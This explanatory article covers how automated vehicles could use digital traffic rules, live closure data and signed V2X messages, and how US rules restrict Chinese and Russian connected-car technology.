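A sign may limit speed to 20 miles an hour "on school days, 7:30 to 9:00". To obey it, an automated driving system (ADS) has to read the sign, which a tree may hide, and know whether it is a school day. A digital version of the rule would give the exact stretch of road, the limit, the hours and the school calendar. Federal officials are working on machine-readable traffic rules so that one vehicle can comply with the law in many places.

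In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers require local traffic authorities to supply their traffic orders, such as speed limits and parking restrictions, in digital form. In the European Union, a 2023 directive requires member states to make certain road data available digitally. In the United States, thousands of cities and counties set local rules, and many have no spare staff to digitize them.

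Digital rules will sometimes be wrong, so governments need to decide what happens when the data conflicts with a road sign. If the database gives 40 miles an hour and a temporary sign gives 20, the vehicle should follow the sign, because everyone else on the road can see it. The vehicle's operator should then report the error to the authority.

#### Live data on closures

The federal strategy also promotes sharing live data across state lines. Lockridge lists emergency closures, roadworks and temporary lane shifts as possible uses, and the department intends to work with states and industry on common formats. A truck that receives notice of a closure 20 miles ahead can take another route. Without the data, it may not detect the closure until it reaches the cones, when it may have already passed the last exit.

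The accuracy of the data depends on how reliably crews update it. Suppose a crew closes a freeway lane at 9:00 at night, but the closure does not appear in the data until 9:40. If 1,500 vehicles pass each hour and 2 per cent are automated, 20 automated vehicles will reach the cones with no warning and have to recognise the closure themselves, which Waymo's cars failed to do in 2026. States that pay contractors to manage roadworks could make prompt updates a condition of payment. This would cost far less than roadside radios and also improve the navigation apps that human drivers use.

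### Security and foreign technology

A false V2X message could make a car brake for a vehicle that does not exist. To prevent strangers from sending such messages, each device signs its broadcasts with a digital certificate. The issuing system gives each vehicle a changing set of certificates, so that the vehicle is hard to track by its signature. The U.S. Department of Transportation also advised V2X operators to collect as little personal information as possible and keep it for the shortest practical time.

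A valid signature shows that a message came from a recognised device, but the message may still be false because the device is faulty or a hacker controls it. One sensible precaution is to let an unconfirmed message make a vehicle more careful but never less so. For example, a warning of a hidden car could make the ADS slow down, but a message that the junction is clear should not make it speed up. An attacker could still bring traffic to a halt with false warnings, so operators would also need a way to block a compromised device quickly.

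Governments also worry about who makes the equipment. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department adopted a rule against Chinese and Russian technology in connected passenger cars, because it feared that a foreign government could collect data from the cars or interfere with them remotely. The restrictions start with software in model year 2027 and extend to communications hardware in model year 2030. They also cover automated driving software, which is a serious obstacle to Chinese robotaxi companies entering the American market. Britain has so far been more open, as Baidu's tests in London show.
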